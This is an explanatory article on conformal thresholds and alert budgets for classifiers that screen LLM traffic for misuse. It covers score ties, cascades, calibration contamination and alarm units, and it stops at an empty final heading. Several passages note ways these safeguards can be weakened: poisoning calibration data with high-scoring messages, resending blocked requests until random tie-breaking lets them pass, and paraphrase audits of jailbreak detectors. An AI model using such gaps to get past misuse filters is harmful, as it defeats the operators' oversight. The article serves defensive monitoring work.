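# Alert budgets for misuse classifiers on LLM traffic: conformal thresholds and what they guarantee when traffic changes

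## What is an alert budget, and why does each misuse classifier need its own threshold?

Companies that offer large language models (LLMs) to the public use automatic classifiers to screen traffic for misuse. A misuse classifier gives each piece of traffic a score for one category of harmful use, such as fraud or help with biological weapons, with higher scores for more suspicious traffic. The operator chooses a threshold, and any score above it raises an alert. Each alert leads to a refused answer, extra computing time or work for a reviewer, so the operator has to limit the number of alerts. An alert budget is that limit, written as a share of traffic.

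Systems respond to alerts in different ways. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud et al., 2026) presents a classifier for teams that review logged conversations. It returns 14 scores per item, one for each harm category, and a team can attach a different threshold and review action to each. Other systems act before the user sees the answer. On OpenAI's GPT-5 thinking models, according to *Exstill* (2026), a fast topical classifier first checks for biology, and a reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the response. An alert from the first classifier means little more than that the subject has come up. A classifier's accuracy is therefore only part of what matters. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) points out that operators deploy a score together with a rule for combining scores and a threshold that may stop a run, escalate it or call a person.

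### The counts behind the terms

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and 100 of them, one in 100,000, are harmful. Suppose also that a classifier flags 10,000 conversations, including 80 of the harmful ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,920 | 9,989,980 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

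The alert rate is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, which is 10,000 in 10 million, or 0.1%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that it flags, which is 9,920 in 9,999,900, or 0.0992%. Recall is the share of harmful traffic that it flags, which is 80 in 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged traffic that is harmful, which is 80 in 10,000, or 0.8%.

A better classifier would not raise that precision by much. If it caught all 100 harmful conversations and still raised 10,000 alerts, precision would be 1%. In general, precision cannot exceed the share of traffic that is harmful divided by the alert rate, however good the classifier is. For half the alerts to be right at 80% recall, the classifier could flag only 80 harmless conversations a day, or one in 125,000. Although 10,000 alerts a day is only 0.1% of traffic, reviewing them at two minutes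 each would take 333 hours, or about 42 people working eight-hour days.

This is why operators tend to start from capacity. Managers know how many reviewers are on shift, but setting a precision target requires knowing how common misuse is, which nobody knows exactly. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, also treat the threshold as a way to fit a monitor's sensitivity to how many false positives people can review. They fix the largest tolerable false-positive rate first, then look for the best detection under it.

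A budget can cap either the alert rate or the false-positive rate. The alert rate is the natural choice for a review team, since reviewers have to read the correct alerts too. The false-positive rate fits automatic blocking better, because it measures how often the system blocks people who did nothing wrong. When misuse is rare, the two rates are nearly equal, as with the 0.1% and 0.0992% above. An operator can then count alerts, which requires no labels, instead of having someone judge which conversations were harmless. The rates differ more when the budget is about as small as the share of misuse. They also differ on benchmarks. Of the 3,195 requests in Ovalle and colleagues' test set, 1,479 are harmful, and the threshold that limits their classifier to flagging 5% of the safe requests flags about 39% of all requests.

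To choose a threshold, the operator needs a calibration set of past traffic that was not used to train the classifier. Its scores show how high harmless or ordinary cases tend to score. For a 0.1% alert rate, the threshold is roughly the score that one in a thousand calibration scores exceeds. This method depends only on the order of the scores, so it works whatever units the classifier uses.

### Why 0.9 is not one threshold

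Misuse classifiers score text in different units. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the monitored model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text, and outputs a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A model fine-tuned for classification usually outputs a probability between 0 and 1. An LLM with instructions in its prompt may output a whole number from 0 to 100. A threshold of 0.9 is a probability of 0.9 for the fine-tuned model, but for the probe it is a logit equivalent to a probability of 0.71. On the LLM's scale, the same threshold flags every score except 0.

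Converting the scores to a common scale does not solve the problem. Dividing the LLM's score by 100 and putting the logit through the standard logistic function makes all three scores run from 0 to 1, but each classifier still ranks cases as before, and its alert rate still depends on how much traffic it scores above 0.9. The probabilities also depend on the classifier's training data. Developers often train on sets where harmful examples are plentiful, sometimes half the total. If a score of 0.9 is accurate on a set that is half harmful, it means the odds that a conversation is harmful are nine to one. In traffic where one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of about one to 11,000.

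Ovalle and colleagues found that, at the same cut-off of 0.5, their classifier flags 11.6% of safe requests and Shieldstral, a safeguard model from Mistral, flags 17.4%. On the models' responses the order reverses, with their classifier flagging 5.8% and Shieldstral 4.5%, so no single correction factor could convert one classifier's rates into the other's. Across all the models they tested, each at its default setting, the share of safe requests flagged ranged from 4.8% to 29.3%. Their test set includes hard borderline cases, so these rates don't predict those on ordinary traffic, but they show how much classifiers can differ at their default settings. On *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, the customary 0.5 was a poor choice even for individual classifiers. Two fine-tuned safeguard models did best near 0.1 on a measure that combines precision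 and recall, while changing the cut-off had little effect on a prompted general-purpose model.

A small alert budget depends on how a classifier scores the highest-scoring harmless traffic, and some classifiers give much of that traffic the same score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a safeguard model that reasons in text before giving its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores are at zero or one. If, for example, 2% of harmless cases get the top score, any threshold flags either none of the harmless cases or at least 2% of them, so the operator can only meet a budget of 0.1% by switching the classifier off. Good calibration in the other common sense of the word, where 70% of the cases scored at 70% turn out to be harmful, doesn't prevent this problem.

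Whole-number scores cause a milder version of the same problem. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a probe and several prompted LLMs so that each would flag at most 1% of 3,846 benign traces, or 38 traces. A trace is the full record of an agent's run. The probe flagged 38, but the LLM Kimi K3 flagged only 23, leaving about two fifths of its budget unused, because so many traces shared the next score down that flagging them too would have exceeded the limit. Pramod and colleagues have their monitors score from 1 to 10 and average several samples, which at least creates values between the whole numbers.

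Some classifiers return only a decision, with no score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses Google's Gemini models as prompted classifiers of this kind. The operator has no threshold to adjust, but can rewrite the prompt and measure how the alert rate changes.

Even a single classifier may need more than one threshold. Alfano and colleagues set separate thresholds for users' requests and for the model's assistance because harmless requests and harmless assistance score differently. They keep each threshold in its classifier's units.

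### A cascade in production

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name, built at Anthropic, that shows how these choices fit together. The system guards Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is named after the "constitution" its developers use to generate training examples, a set of written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The first version, from 2025, used one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. It added about 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited its use.

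The newer system has two stages. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes, a linear probe scores the exchange token by token, and a running average smooths the scores so that a single odd token does not raise an alert. If the smoothed score passes a first threshold, the exchange goes to a stronger classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier judges the response together with the prompt. The final score is a weighted sum of the two logits, 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's, and the system refuses if that sum passes a second threshold. The sum has its own distribution, so neither component's old threshold would apply to it.

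Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment, a trial on live traffic, from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the final flag rate was 0.05%. On 10 million exchanges a day, that would make 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals, so the second stage flags about one in 110 of the exchanges it receives. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can tolerate many false positives because an alert there leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

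The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% compares figures from different periods and different implementations. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier design themselves, it refused 0.073% of production traffic, and against that baseline the improvement is about a third instead of 87%. Two intermediate designs, which both needed more compute, refused slightly less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The paper defines the 0.05% as the proportion of queries refused, which is an alert rate, while Anthropic's announcement calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries, which is a false-positive rate. These are separate quantities, though the difference would hardly matter with misuse as rare as in the table above.

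The first threshold sets the load on the second stage, and a simple formula shows how strongly. In 2025 Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, wrote the cost of a cascade as

total cost = cost of stage one + *f* × cost of stage two,

where *f* is the share of harmless traffic that the first stage passes on. They counted only harmless traffic because they assumed harmful inputs to be a negligible share of the whole. An intermediate version of Constitutional Classifiers++ had a small language model as its first stage, at about a third of the second stage's cost, and escalated about 10% of traffic. Taking the second stage's cost as 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, with some 77% of it in the first stage. The probe reuses activations that the main model has already computed, so its cost is close to zero, and the total falls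 to about 0.055. That is the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

It also makes the operator's costs more sensitive to the threshold. In the intermediate version, doubling the escalated share from 10% to 20% would have raised the total cost by less than a quarter, whereas with a probe in front, doubling the share doubles the total cost. The share can also change while the threshold stays the same. If traffic changed so that 8% of exchanges scored above it, the second stage would need 45% more capacity. For the intermediate version, the developers set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from their own testing, and the load on the second stage followed from that choice.

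Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead study a cascade with two thresholds on the probe's score. Cases with low scores pass, those with high scores raise an alert at once, and only the uncertain middle, about 8% of cases in one configuration, goes to an LLM. They choose thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. This penalises false alarms but doesn't cap the number of alerts, so an operator with a fixed number of reviewers would still have to check whether they could handle the resulting alert rate.

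Every method of choosing a threshold relies on past data. Cunningham and colleagues set both their rebuilt version of the earlier system and a single classifier over whole exchanges to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. On production traffic, the first refused 0.073% and the second 0.038%. Both stayed within the budget, but their rates differed by almost a factor of two despite having the same target on the same data. A classifier can also exceed its budget on some kinds of traffic. The probe of Alfano and colleagues, set to flag at most 1% of benign traces, flagged 0.98% of those in the test set, but the rate was 0.21% on synthetic traces, 1.32% on deployment data and 3.61% on traces from one outside vendor. If an operator's traffic shifted towards that last kind, the same classifier and threshold could flag more than three times the budget. Ovalle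 and colleagues accordingly advise teams to set thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations. A conformal threshold adds a mathematical cap on the flag rate, but the cap depends on new traffic resembling the old, and traffic changes over time.

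## How does a conformal threshold cap the alert rate?

The operator sets a conformal threshold by picking the calibration score at a chosen rank. The cap on alerts follows from a counting argument that works for any classifier and any distribution of scores, as long as the cases are exchangeable. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call a list of random values exchangeable if every reordering has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, and so is a random sample from a finite log.

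Suppose an operator takes 10,000 conversations from June's log, shuffles them and treats the last one as new. Each conversation was equally likely to come last, so exchangeability holds by construction. If the calibration conversations come from June and the new one from July, the operator has to assume exchangeability, meaning that nothing relevant changed in between.

### The rank argument

Let *n* be the number of calibration scores and *a* the budget. The operator sorts the scores from lowest to highest and computes

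*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *a*)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, and any new score strictly above it raises an alert.

Assume for now that no two scores are equal, and insert the new score into the sorted list. Under exchangeability it is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places. It exceeds the threshold when at least *k* calibration scores lie below it, which puts it in one of the places from *k* + 1 to *n* + 1. There are *n* + 1 − *k* such places, so

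chance of an alert = (*n* + 1 − *k*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *a*.

The inequality holds because *k* is at least (*n* + 1)(1 − *a*). Rounding up adds less than 1 to *k*, so the chance is also greater than *a* − 1/(*n* + 1), which leaves little of the budget unused.

With 9,999 calibration scores and a budget of 0.1%, *k* is 10,000 × 0.999 = 9,990. The 9,990th smallest of 9,999 scores is the 10th largest, so nine calibration scores lie above the threshold. A new score raises an alert if it ranks in the top 10 when added to the calibration scores, which has a probability of 10 in 10,000, or exactly 0.1%.

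The *n* + 1 in the formula counts the new case along with the calibration cases. A simpler rule would flag the share *a* of the calibration scores. With 100 scores and a 1% budget, that rule leaves one score above the threshold. Two of the 101 possible positions for a new score are then above the threshold, so the chance of an alert is nearly 2%. The conformal rule uses the highest score as the threshold, which makes the chance 1 in 101. The difference between the rules shrinks as the calibration set grows. Alfano and colleagues let each of their classifiers flag up to 38 of 3,846 benign traces to stay within 1%, and the conformal rule would have allowed 37.

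Researchers often write the same rule as a conformal p-value:

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above the new score) / (*n* + 1).

The classifier raises an alert when *p* is at most *a*. In the example with 9,999 scores, that happens when no more than nine calibration scores equal or exceed the new one, which is the same condition as before. A p-value of 0.001 means the same thing for every classifier, so an operator with many classifiers can use p-values as a common scale. A p-value is not the probability that the conversation is harmless.

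Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) note in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that the proof does not depend on the classifier's accuracy. A classifier that assigned random scores would keep to its budget as well as a good one, though its recall would be no higher than its alert rate. The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. The threshold from a single set can produce a long-run alert rate above or below the budget, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*.

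The calibration cases can't come from the training data, because a classifier tends to score cases it has trained on differently from new ones, which breaks the symmetry between them. *Brain-Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of LLM agents that take commands from brain signals, measured this effect on a model that confirms the user's intention. With a target of 5% false acceptances, calibrating on separate data gave a rate of 5.3%, while calibrating on the model's training data gave 9.1%.

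### All traffic or harmless traffic

The rank argument caps alerts on whatever kind of traffic the calibration set represents. A random sample of all traffic caps the overall alert rate. It needs no labels, because it should contain harmful cases in the same proportion as the traffic does. To cap the false-positive rate instead, the calibration set must be a sample of harmless traffic, and someone must first confirm that each case is harmless.

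Calibrating on harmful traffic gives a different kind of cap. *Conf-Guard* (2026) describes a method for halting conversations in which a user tries to jailbreak a model, that is, to talk it out of its safety rules. Its calibration set contains only malicious conversations, so the guarantee limits the share of attacks that succeed but not the number of alerts.

It is easy to calibrate a threshold for the overall alert rate but report it as a false-positive rate. *NOS-Gate* (2026), an intrusion detector for home networks, sets its thresholds from a high quantile of unlabelled past traffic but states its 1% and 0.1% budgets as false-positive rates. If the past traffic includes attacks, this quantile limits the total alert rate, including alerts on attacks. The false-positive rate then has to be measured separately, as the NOS-Gate evaluation does on attack-free traffic.

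If *m* is the share of traffic that is harmful, the two rates are related by

alert rate = (1 − *m*) × false-positive rate + *m* × recall.

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier catches 80% of these. A threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless traffic then produces an alert rate of about 0.18%, and the review team gets nearly twice the work it planned for.

A cap on the alert rate also caps the false-positive rate if the classifier flags at least as large a share of harmful cases as of harmless ones. An operator without labels can therefore calibrate on all traffic and still keep the false-positive rate within the budget. This loses some recall where misuse is common, because correct alerts use up part of the budget.

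### Misuse hidden in the calibration set

A threshold for the total alert rate uses no labels, so labelling errors cannot affect it. Unnoticed misuse is part of the traffic, and removing it from the sample would be a mistake. Similar cases will keep arriving and will raise alerts that were not allowed for when the threshold was set.

A threshold for the false-positive rate is more exposed to labelling errors. Harmful cases mislabelled as harmless tend to score high, so they push the threshold up. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two classes whose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, one centred on 0 and the other on 2. If the first class is harmless, the second is harmful, and 15% of the cases labelled harmless are actually harmful, the threshold that flags 5% of this mixture is 2.52. It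 flags only 0.6% of the truly harmless cases and 30% of the harmful ones. With a correctly labelled calibration set, the threshold would be 1.64 and would flag 64% of the harmful cases.

The damage depends on how the rate of hidden misuse in the calibration set compares with the alert budget. With 9,999 calibration scores and a budget of 0.1%, nine scores lie above the threshold. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the set contains about ten harmful cases, enough to account for all nine of those scores. If the rate is one in 100,000, the set probably contains none.

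Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a general bound. For a calibration set with *n*₀ harmless and *n*₁ unnoticed harmful cases,

false-positive rate ≤ *a* − [*n*₁ / (*n*₀ + 1)] × (1 − *a* − *F*),

where *F* is the expected share of the hidden harmful cases that score at or below the threshold. For a classifier that works, *F* is well below 1 − *a*, and the bound is tighter than the budget. The bound rises above the budget only if the classifier flags the hidden misuse less often than the budget allows for harmless traffic. Even when it flags none of it (*F* = 1), the bound is only *a* × [1 + *n*₁/(*n*₀ + 1)], so contamination of 1% would raise a cap of 0.1% to about 0.101%. Hidden misuse is thus a much greater threat to recall than to the budget. An attacker could take advantage of this by sending many high-scoring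 messages while the operator is collecting calibration data.

Deleting the highest scores to remove harmful cases also removes the high-scoring harmless cases that set the threshold. Bashari and colleagues compared this approach with a method in which a person labels the 50 highest-scoring cases and removes only the true outliers, which correspond to harmful cases here. They used six image datasets and a target of 1%.

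| Outliers in calibration set | False-positive rate, no cleaning | Top scores deleted | Top 50 labelled | Gain in detections from labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 17% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 52% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 79% |

Labelling 50 cases at random and calibrating on the clean ones detected nothing. With at most 50 calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, so no case can meet a 1% target. The proof for labelling the top scores assumes that people label at most *a*(*n* + 1) cases, which is 10 in the example with 9,999 scores. On a separate dataset, labelling more cases than this limit did not push the error rate above its target.

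The opposite labelling error has the same effect as deleting top scores. If reviewers mislabel high-scoring harmless cases as misuse and leave them out, the threshold ends up too low and the false-positive rate exceeds its cap. This can also happen when reviewers make no mistakes. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), a study of email filtering, points out that confirmed-harmless examples often come from cases that a system cleared automatically. A set built this way lacks the harmless cases that looked suspicious.

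### Tied scores

When several cases share a score, the new case no longer has a unique rank. The comparison is strict, so a score equal to the threshold doesn't trigger an alert. Ties can therefore only make alerts rarer, and the cap still holds. But the classifier is no longer guaranteed to use nearly all of its budget, because that half of the result requires scores without ties, as *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) explains.

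In the earlier example, where 2% of harmless cases share the top score, a classifier with a 0.1% budget flags nothing if it flags only scores above the threshold. If it also flagged scores equal to the threshold, it would flag 2% of harmless cases, 20 times the budget. This mistake is easy to make in code. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a system that warns when an LLM agent's run is likely to fail, flags scores at or above its threshold, but sets that threshold to the next number the computer can represent above the chosen calibration score. This has the same effect as flagging only scores above the calibration score.

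LLMs that state their confidence as a number produce many tied scores. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) tested 25 combinations of model and question set and found between 1 and 13 distinct confidence levels, with a median of 6. In the median case, 58% of answers shared the most common level. The paper counted a confident yes and an equally confident no as one level, so there may be a few more places to set an alert threshold. Its questions were far more balanced than real traffic, with 62% to 66% positive answers.

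When Sun and colleagues asked models for scores with three decimal places, the ranking of cases got worse in all six combinations they tested. Reading the model's internal probabilities for "yes" and "no" gave 24 to 91 score levels from a single call, but those probabilities were available for only two of the nine models. Combining ten queries per case instead of using one raised the median to 228 levels, but sometimes worsened the ranking for models that were already strong.

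### A test on phishing and spam

Bista and colleagues measured how tied scores affect recall at a target false-positive rate of 1%. They assembled 39,935 public emails and compared three classifiers. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to detect phishing, and prompted two older general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, to return a probability of phishing. BERT produced 1,176 distinct scores, Claude 11 and GPT-4o 10.

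For each classifier, they tried four ways of setting the threshold. Three used a validation set of 3,742 emails. One of these applied a threshold to the raw scores, and the other two transformed the scores first. Temperature scaling divided the logits by a fitted constant, and isotonic regression converted scores to probabilities with a fitted rising step function. The fourth, the conformal method, used a separate set of 2,000 harmless emails. The test set held 3,911 harmless and 4,080 unwanted emails.

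| Classifier | Method | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Raw threshold or temperature scaling | 0.996 | 0.8% |
| BERT | Isotonic regression | 0.997 | 1.3% |
| BERT | Conformal | 0.995 | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Raw, temperature or isotonic | 0.938 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Conformal | 0.875 | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | Raw, temperature or isotonic | 0.887 | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | Conformal | 0.564 | 0.1% |

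Temperature scaling and isotonic regression made no difference for the two prompted models. Neither method can reorder the scores or split a tied group, so with only 10 or 11 distinct scores, the threshold fell in the same gap each time. The conformal method met the target for all three classifiers, but Bista and colleagues consider the resulting loss of recall unacceptable for GPT-4o.

Claude's raw threshold overshot the 1% limit fourfold, which chance cannot explain. If 4% of harmless emails scored high enough to raise an alert, about 68 of the 1,705 harmless emails in the validation set should have done so too, but the 1% limit allows only 17. The threshold may have overshot because it flagged every email tied at the cut-off score. If so, a strict comparison on the validation set would have removed most of the overshoot, and the table overstates the benefit of the conformal correction.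 Bista and colleagues say that a raw threshold chosen with knowledge of the test labels could match the conformal one exactly, because both divide the same ranking of emails by score.

Coarse scores also limit how precisely an operator can control the alert rate. Claude's results were identical at targets of 1% and 5% because no usable cut-off lay between them. At a target of 0.1%, which is closer to the budgets that operators of large services need, Claude's recall was 0.040, compared with 0.968 for BERT.

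Averaging scores over several runs improved GPT-4o's recall. With some randomness in its answers, a single run gave 33 distinct scores and a recall of 0.285 under the conformal threshold. The mean of three runs gave 105 distinct scores and a recall of 0.732, with the false-positive rate still at about 0.5%. That recall is also higher than the 0.564 GPT-4o reached without randomness, but averaging takes three calls per email, and the operator has to settle on the averaging procedure before calibrating.

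Random tie-breaking is cheaper. The system draws a number *U* between 0 and 1 for each case and computes

*p* = [*G* + *U*(*E* + 1)] / (*n* + 1),

where *G* is the number of calibration scores above the new score and *E* the number equal to it. This flags a random part of the tied group and uses the whole budget. GPT-4o's recall rose to 0.800 at a false-positive rate of 1.1%, which Bista and colleagues put down to chance in a finite test set. But 17.2% of its decisions now depended on the draw, and two runs with different random seeds disagreed on 7.0% of emails. Reviewers would find it hard to explain why one of two identical messages raised an alert. A user could also resend a blocked request until it passed, unless the system fixed the draw for each text.

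For BERT, which had few ties, the conformal threshold modestly reduced false positives. In a simulated inbox where 2% of emails were unwanted, it produced 58 per 10,000 emails, compared with 83 for the raw threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction was 10 to 43.

In all these results, the calibration and test emails had the same mix of sources. Bista and colleagues also calibrated on harmless emails from one source and tested on harmless emails from another. The Enron emails are body text only, while those from SpamAssassin, a public spam-filtering collection, include full headers. With a threshold calibrated on Enron, BERT flagged 2.1% of the SpamAssassin emails, about twice the 1% budget, compared with 1.1% when the threshold also came from SpamAssassin. With a SpamAssassin threshold, GPT-4o flagged 1.7% of the Enron emails, up from 0.1% with an Enron threshold. Claude stayed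 below 1% in both directions. Its coarse scores had kept its alert rate below the budget when the sources matched, but GPT-4o's scores were just as coarse and it still exceeded the budget when the source changed.

The emails come from old public collections, and 71% of the unwanted ones are ordinary spam, so the recall figures are weak evidence of recall on rarer and better-disguised misuse. The effect of ties on small budgets follows from arithmetic, so it should also hold on other data.

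### When paraphrases are the calibration set

*Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, ICML 2026) applies the rank argument to harmless paraphrases of a prompt. It assumes that the paraphrases are exchangeable, so a classifier should be equally likely to give its highest score to any of them. The audit covered five classifiers (Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4) and started from 150 prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections of prompts that look harmful but aren't.

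At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of the harmless paraphrases. These prompts, like the borderline cases of Ovalle and colleagues, are much harder to classify than ordinary traffic. Punjabi then gave each prompt its own threshold, calibrated on paraphrases, and false-positive rates ranged from 11% to 23%. Detection fell too. At the default thresholds, the classifiers had detected between 36% and 100% of the attacks in JailbreakBench. With the new thresholds, four of the five detected only 10% to 14%, and Llama Guard 4 detected 42%.

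This kind of exchangeability protects the cap from changes in what users ask about, because a cap that holds for every harmless prompt separately also holds for any mixture of them. Exchangeability can still fail, because a person wrote the original prompt and software usually writes the paraphrases. A classifier that reacts to the difference in style will rank the original too high or too low.

The method also needs many paraphrases to meet a small budget. With nine paraphrases, the smallest possible p-value is 10%, and a budget of 0.1% would take at least 999 paraphrases of every prompt. A more serious problem is low recall. Suppose a classifier recognises a harmful request in any wording and scores all its paraphrases equally high. If the threshold comes only from those paraphrases, the test flags the original no more often than a harmless prompt. The test can detect an attack only if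 the attack's exact wording makes it score higher than its paraphrases. A threshold set from other people's harmless traffic avoids this problem because it compares the harmful request with harmless ones.

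## What should be counted, and how many calibration cases does a small budget need?

The rank argument caps the chance of an alert on one new case, but the operator has to decide what counts as a case. This alarm unit, for which the operator counts at most one alert, could be a message, a conversation, an agent's run, or everything a user sends in a month. The budget should use the unit that best matches the work or harm an alert causes. Reviewers usually read a whole conversation, so five flagged messages in it take them about as long as one, and the budget should count conversations. If the system suspends accounts, a single false alert in a month can get a harmless user suspended, so the budget should count each user's month as one case.

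### How a small rate grows

If a classifier flags each harmless message with probability *p*, and the messages are independent, the chance of at least one alert in *n* messages is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Rate per message | 10 messages | 50 messages | 300 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 95.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 25.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 3.0% |

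If alerts are independent and 0.1% of harmless messages raise one, a user who sends 300 harmless messages in a month has about a one in four chance of raising at least one alert. Without independence, as Gao points out, the chance can lie anywhere between *p* and *np*. It equals *p* if an alert on one message always means alerts on all the others, and *np* if no unit contains two alerts. Messages in a conversation share a writer and usually a subject, so alerts tend to cluster and the true figure is probably below the one in the table, though the per-message rate alone isn't enough to work out how far below.

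Most chats are short enough to keep the growth modest. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that multi-turn conversations averaged 3.5 turns in half a day of traffic to a reasoning model on Alibaba's cloud. An agent's run may take hundreds of steps, which makes a per-step budget of 0.1% close to meaningless.

### One score per conversation

The remedy is to give each conversation a single score, the highest that any of its messages received, and to calibrate on those scores. This score is above the threshold exactly when at least one message is, so the rank argument applies with conversations as the cases, however the messages within a conversation depend on one another. The system can still raise the alert at the first message that crosses the threshold. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) instead scores an agent's run with a formula that gives a high value when any important step looks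 risky, and it also doesn't require the steps to be independent.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested this kind of calibration on text that a model is still writing. Their CRC Monitor is named after conformal risk control, which extends the conformal threshold to other measures of loss. A separate model scores the safety of the output after each step (a token, a line of reasoning or a turn of conversation). The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe sequences that trigger an alarm at any step.

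To calibrate the monitor, the operator counts how many of *n* safe sequences would raise an alarm at each candidate threshold. The monitor uses the highest threshold for which

(number of safe sequences with an alarm + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *a*.

With 9,999 safe sequences and a limit of 0.1%, at most nine may raise an alarm. This is the same number as in the earlier example because the rule is the conformal threshold applied to each sequence's worst score.

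The CRC Monitor's false-alarm rate stayed within its limit on mathematical reasoning and on two collections of harmful exchanges, but detection depended heavily on the scoring model. On FineHarm, where that model had been fine-tuned to spot harm token by token, the monitor caught nearly everything. On conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers, it used the general-purpose safeguard Llama Guard and did much worse. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports a detection rate of 32% on those conversations with a false-alarm limit of 20%. A more elaborate method, e-valuator, weighs the whole history of scores and caught 54%, but the CRC Monitor raised its alarms earlier, after about 26% of the conversation on average compared with 55% for e-valuator.

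The lowest limit in these tests was 5%, which is 50 times a budget of 0.1%. The experiments therefore confirm the method for whole sequences but give little evidence about recall at the budgets of a large service.

A single threshold on the highest score also uses much of the alert budget on long conversations. Suppose 90% of conversations have 3 messages and 10% have 50, and that messages are independent. To flag 0.1% of conversations, the threshold must flag about 0.013% of messages. It then flags 0.04% of short conversations and 0.65% of long ones, so the long ones account for about 65% of the alerts. Schirmer and colleagues note a related weakness, that scores may change systematically from early steps to late ones, and suggest separate thresholds for each step as future work.

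### Many messages, few users

Calibrating on conversations handles dependence within each conversation, but one user may have hundreds of conversations. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, explain why this breaks exchangeability. If the calibration set holds several observations from the same person and the new case comes from someone else, swapping the new case with one of those observations changes the joint distribution, because the old observation shares a person with others in the set and the new case does not.

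The marginal cap can then fail too. Suppose one user in 100 writes crime fiction, and a violence classifier scores all of that user's messages above everyone else's. The operator calibrates for a 1% alert rate on 1,000 messages, 100 from each of ten users. About 90% of such calibration sets contain no crime writer. Thresholds from those sets flag 1% of ordinary messages and every message by a crime writer, or 2% of traffic. In the other 10% of sets, the crime writers' messages push the threshold so high that it flags only about 0.1% of traffic. The average alert rate across all sets is 1.8%, nearly twice the cap. With one message from each of 1,000 users, the average would be at most 1%.

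Real traffic is more concentrated than this. Xiang and colleagues found that 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests to one of Alibaba's models, and that ten of 25,913 clients sent half of the requests to a reasoning model. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) studied 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of another platform and found that most models got the majority of their traffic from relatively few users.

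A rule of thumb in *Posterior Conformal Prediction* (2024) helps estimate how this affects a calibration set. It defines the effective sample size as one over the sum of the squared weights, where the weights add up to 1. Using each client's share of traffic as its weight gives the number of independent cases the data would be equivalent to if all of a client's messages carried the same information. Even if the 29 large clients had equal shares, the effective size would be about 36. For the reasoning model, it would be at most 40. Adding more requests from the same clients would not raise either number.

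This is the worst case. A client in these data may be an application with thousands of people behind it, whose messages differ. For users with *m* messages each, survey statisticians divide the sample size by

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *r* is the correlation between two messages from the same user. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) studies this problem for thresholds taken from pooled data. There the relevant correlation is between two yes-or-no facts, whether each message scores above the threshold. If 200 users contribute 50 messages each and the correlation is 0.1, the divisor is 5.9, and 10,000 messages are worth about 1,700.

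### Calibrating across users

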